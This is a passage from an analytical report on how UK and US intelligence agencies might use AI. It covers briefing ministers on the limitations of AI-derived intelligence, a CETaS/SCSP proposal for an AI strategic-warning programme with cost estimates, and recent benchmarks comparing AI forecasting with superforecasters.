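The researchers are less careful when they discuss the future. They expect decision-makers to want less assurance as AI becomes part of everyday life, and think the expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But finding a chatbot useful for drafting speeches doesn't teach a minister anything about a classifier that looks for state-run accounts. Ellison warns that analysts who are familiar with digital technology may become more trusting and less critical of what AI generates, and there is little reason to think ministers would be different.

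More information about uncertainty may not solve the problem. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, says it is unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that large AI models generate, or how much it affects their trust. Presentation also matters. Research described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* found that experts who showed AI pictures of the future directly to lay people could make that future look too certain, and the lay people then saw no need for the experts.

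Training for ministers still seems worthwhile, but its organisers should measure whether officials learn to trust reliable results more than unreliable ones, because a course that makes them more confident in both has made them worse at reading intelligence. They could give officials two assessments based on the same classifier, one with a low base rate and one with a high base rate, and see whether they respond differently.

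### What has happened since April 2024?

On the day the report came out, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" its findings. His government lost office less than three months later. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that PHIA has issued the guidance on AI or that the JIO has introduced the briefings.

PHIA had an obvious opportunity to address AI in March 2025, when the UK government published its guidance on explaining uncertainty alongside the analytical standards. Neither document mentions AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) says on its website that it leads projects on crowd forecasting and the impact of emerging technologies, but it does not mention guidance on AI-enriched intelligence there. The JIO helped commission the study, and it houses PHIA, the office that would have to act on the study's first recommendation.

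The civil service has done more about AI in general. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* quotes the government's February 2025 description of its AI Playbook, which covers what AI can and cannot do and how to limit its risks. The civil service's 2026 annual training campaign has the theme "AI in Action", according to the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning and development*. The Playbook and the campaign may help officials with the basics, but neither is the training for national security decision-makers that CETaS proposed.

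Classified guidance may well exist, but outsiders know little about this area. In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* investigated British agencies' use of AI, but it had to rely on limited public information and assumptions. Still, PHIA publishes the Yardstick, and it could publish standard terms for AI's limitations without revealing which systems the agencies use.

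The United States has not settled these questions either, including how much confidence to attach to insights from AI. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said recently that analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite such insights, according to The Cipher Brief.

### If ministers ask the AI themselves

CETaS's proposals assume that an analyst writes an assessment and a minister reads it. Chris Taylor of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) questions that assumption in *Australia’s intelligence community can’t meet the AI age with an analogue product* (The Strategist, 2026), a summary of a longer ASPI report. Taylor thinks ministers who are used to AI will expect intelligence to be just as quick and interactive, and that agencies will lose influence if they can't provide it.

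Taylor describes three possible uses of AI. Ministers might directly question a secure AI system that searches the agencies' holdings. AI might tailor the form and content of intelligence to each reader. Or it might automatically remove sensitive details so that agencies could share reports more quickly. Taylor sees benefits in all three, but warns of false confidence and of systems that readers can steer towards the answers they want.

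Direct questioning would be the hardest to reconcile with CETaS's approach, because no analyst would account for the model's error rates before the minister saw its answer. Someone would have to build the base-rate check and the Yardstick into the system, then test whether it applied them properly. Tailoring is closer to CETaS's layered approach, in which every minister reads the same main judgement and some read more. But if intelligence were fully tailored, ministers could arrive at a meeting having read different accounts of the same threat, which Taylor recognises could undermine their shared understanding.

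Taylor wants agencies to redesign their products to make human judgement more visible. The argument is plausible, but it concerns what customers may come to want and includes no test like the CETaS exercise. According to The Strategist's *AI is revolutionising journalism. Intelligence is next*, the project's supporters are the consultancy KPMG and Fivecast, an open-source intelligence company. Both have an interest in change. Fivecast's co-founder discussed the findings with Taylor in ASPI's *Special episode*.

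Parts of the future Taylor describes already exist in the United States. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers there with minimal human involvement.

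## Can AI give early warning of wars and crises?

In April 2025 CETaS and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US organisation that urges intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, published the study *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025). The study concluded that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably or forecast their consequences with high accuracy.

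The team reviewed three years of literature and evaluated commercial AI products and scenario-modelling tools. In late 2024 it interviewed academics, people from industry, and British and American officials who produce or use conflict forecasts. Knack and Balakrishnan had already published a longer version of the technology chapter in November 2024, as *The State of AI for Strategic Warning*. The study reports no forecasting test of its own, so its main finding summarises published work and expert opinion at the time.

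### What the models of 2025 could do

Balakrishnan and colleagues found three kinds of forecasting model, which work over very different periods:

- **Instability scores, over years.** These models rate how likely each country is to become unstable, and some vendors claim to see two years ahead. The scores often tell policymakers little they didn't know. Few people need a model to tell them that Niger is less stable than Denmark.
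- **Outcomes of expected events, over months.** An election is the standard example, because the date is known and there are polls and economic data to work from. The study's summary table gives the window as months, but its text says that these models tend to do best over weeks.
- **Locations of events, over days to weeks.** These models combine satellite images with social and traditional media, for instance to work out where troops are and where they might go next. Developers often limit them to a week or less and to small areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

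The study also mentions that a company called Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that the US military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks. These successes are encouraging, but they are hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms each system raised.

Scarce and inconsistent data is one of the two main obstacles. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but wars and coups are rare and their causes vary from place to place. Bread subsidies matter to stability in Egypt, for example, while oil matters more in Nigeria. Researchers have recorded past conflicts in incompatible ways, and in some regions nobody collects the data at all. Very little of the existing data covers what calms a crisis.

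The other obstacle is that individuals make unpredictable decisions. A leader may act on impulse or deceive everyone, and even excellent secret intelligence may not reveal what that leader intends. Some of the people who matter are unknown beforehand. No agency would have been watching the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

For these reasons, Balakrishnan and colleagues do not recommend trying to predict exactly when a war will start. They see more promise in using AI to track many indicators of risk and to map possible outcomes immediately after a shock. They think mapping outcomes could be especially valuable for countries that intelligence agencies usually neglect.

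### The three-phase programme

The study proposes that the UK and US build a warning system together, in three phases.

1. **Shared data foundations.** The agencies would agree standards for recording conflicts and fill gaps in priority countries. Besides conventional data, they would collect unusual material such as dating-app data (which can reveal troop movements) and information about how particular leaders think. The aim is a collection covering tens of thousands of conflict and instability events. Most existing collections have at best a few hundred samples.
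2. **A suite of models.** Companies would build large models from open sources, while government would build smaller ones from secret material. Analysts would compare the outputs with one another and with traditional intelligence. Over time, the results would help researchers discard bad theories and develop a "standard model of conflict".
3. **One integrated simulation.** A single platform would combine the risk and stabilising factors and run them thousands of times to see how a conflict might break out. Synthetic data would supplement the historical record.

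The third phase depends on the standard model, which is supposed to explain conflict with the confidence physicists have about atoms. The study's own example of bread and oil suggests that social science may not be able to meet that standard. Synthetic data won't help much if the theory is wrong, because data generated from a theory will tend to fit it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate the cost by comparing each phase with a US military space organisation of similar size, using figures that the Congressional Budget Office published in 2019:

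| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data foundations | 40–300 | under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2. Suite of models | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3. Integrated simulation | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

If the third phase needed a workforce the size of a military department, the start-up cost could reach $3.2 billion, with up to $1.5 billion a year after that.

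These figures are useful for comparing the phases but not for setting a budget, because they describe staff and facilities, and computing could cost far more. The study quotes industry estimates of $10 billion for a frontier model by 2026 and $100 billion for a computing cluster in 2027, and says even these sums may not be enough for the third phase. It expects the agencies to build on private companies' existing spending.

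The final chapter makes four recommendations. The two countries should launch a large, comprehensive effort with clear milestones, and share it between themselves or with the whole Five Eyes alliance (which adds Australia, Canada and New Zealand). They should base it on human-machine teaming, with rigorous safeguards. Finally, policymakers should use the extra time, because it is easy to put off acting on an early warning. The last recommendation gets only a few sentences, although three months' warning is of little use if ministers wait until the final week to act.

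### Would a model have predicted Pearl Harbor?

The agencies would need to know whether the models work before relying on them. Two government interviewees suggested checking whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor, 9/11 or the Arab Spring from the information analysts had beforehand.

Developers can run that test on a small statistical model if they fit it only to earlier data, but not on a modern language model, because its training data includes a great deal about what happened next. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research in which telling models to "pretend not to know" an outcome did not reliably make them behave as if they didn't know it.

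A fair test would need a model whose training data ended before the crisis. For Pearl Harbor, that means a model trained only on text written before 7 December 1941. Far less digitised text survives from before then than current models learn from, so the model's failure would be weak evidence about current models. The testers would also have to supply the documents as they stood at the time, including all the irrelevant ones, because a file historians compiled afterwards already points to the answer.

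The test must also include crises that never happened. All three suggested cases were disasters, so a model that always predicted disaster would get a perfect score. Balakrishnan and colleagues recognise this and propose, for the third phase, testing on conflicts that did and did not break out.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether language models could forecast the escalation of conflicts. A version of Meta's Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little coverage, including Somalia, Myanmar and Yemen. It therefore caught every real escalation, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right.

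More recent crises are easier to use. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares forecasts of events from before and after a model's training cutoff, although a model with a search tool might still find the answer. The safest method is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, record the model's probabilities and wait for the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming AI beat the best human forecasters used questions whose answers were already known.

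### AI against skilled forecasters

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about the future. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* They had a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI model. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25.)

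By July 2026, superforecasters' lead over AI had almost disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On a newer scale, where guessing scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100, superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people an average of 62.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

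Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a separate contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they won by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

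These results come from general forecasting contests, and neither gives a separate score for geopolitics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench contains few of the novel geopolitical questions that decision-makers ask. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its other objections are hard to dismiss. The superforecasters' results date from 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute itself says its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

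Some ForecastBench questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and a forecaster can do well by copying that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't either, so the finding doesn't put them ahead of AI. But it makes the scores a weaker guide to intelligence work, where the questions that matter usually have no market price.

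Taken literally, the 2025 finding still holds, because a score of 68.8 is closer to guessing than to perfection and is not reliable prediction of flashpoints. But the same is true of the best human forecasters, so the finding is no longer much of a reason to prefer humans to AI. An agency has to choose between AI, its own analysts and some combination of the two, and AI now does about as well as the most skilled human forecasters on general questions. Neither contest shows whether AI would match analysts who can also read secret reports.

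The new evidence supports using AI to track risk indicators more than it supports the study's other recommended use. Tracking risk indicators is similar to answering ForecastBench questions generated from regularly updated data, which AI does particularly well. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary results for these questions, some of which are based on ACLED, a database of armed conflict.

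The evidence that AI can map what might follow a shock is weaker, because this involves many questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" A minister deciding how to respond to a coup needs answers to such questions for each possible response. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI had probably still not caught up with the top superforecasters.

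### Is it enough for a model to provoke thought?

Balakrishnan and colleagues adopt an academic interviewee's view that models in the second phase need not be accurate. They say the models "simply have to be thought-provoking for the analyst". This is hard to reconcile with Hughes and colleagues' exercise, in which officials wanted corroboration before they would act on an AI result. It also fits poorly with the rest of the second phase, in which developers would document each model's limitations and measure its performance.

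An inaccurate model can still be useful if it only suggests possibilities. If it describes a route to war that nobody had considered, the analyst can look for evidence in other sources and base the assessment on that. But the study also proposes that analysts compare and combine the models' outputs as data points. Accuracy matters a lot for that, because matching outputs from three inaccurate models can look like corroboration, especially if the models were trained on the same data.

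In the Metaculus contest, a team of the ten best AI systems almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems lost by about 12 points per question. Including the weaker systems made the forecast worse, so an agency that builds a suite of models will have to score them on live questions and drop the poor ones or give them less weight before combining the forecasts. Models it keeps only for ideas should not contribute to the probability given to a minister.

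Even an accurate probability may not be enough, because decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds, as de Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best human forecasters but has since changed position.

### Do the two governments still need the programme?

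Balakrishnan and colleagues argued that better data, rather than more AI research, would overcome many of the technical obstacles. Some of the progress since then has come from better AI methods instead. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It matched superforecasters without a standard model of conflict or a vast simulation. This weakens the case for the third phase, which is also the most speculative.

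The case for the first phase is stronger. Llama's failure on poorly covered countries suggests that a model can't make up for missing knowledge by reasoning alone. Search can fill some of the gaps. De Neufville, for example, describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. But an agent can't find information that nobody has collected. Better records would help whichever models the agencies use, and at $10–60 million a year the first phase is also the cheapest.

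Neither government appears to have responded publicly to the report, though agencies may be doing similar work under other names. When the report came out, The Stack thought its call for transatlantic cooperation might be a "forlorn hope", given Washington's increasingly isolationist outlook. That June, SCSP was still urging American agencies to invest in AI for warning, in Townhall's *The Intelligence Community's Strategic Imperative* (2025). Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain's new government has recently raised its ambitions for military AI. Those ambitions may make money easier to find, but they are not a commitment to build a warning system.
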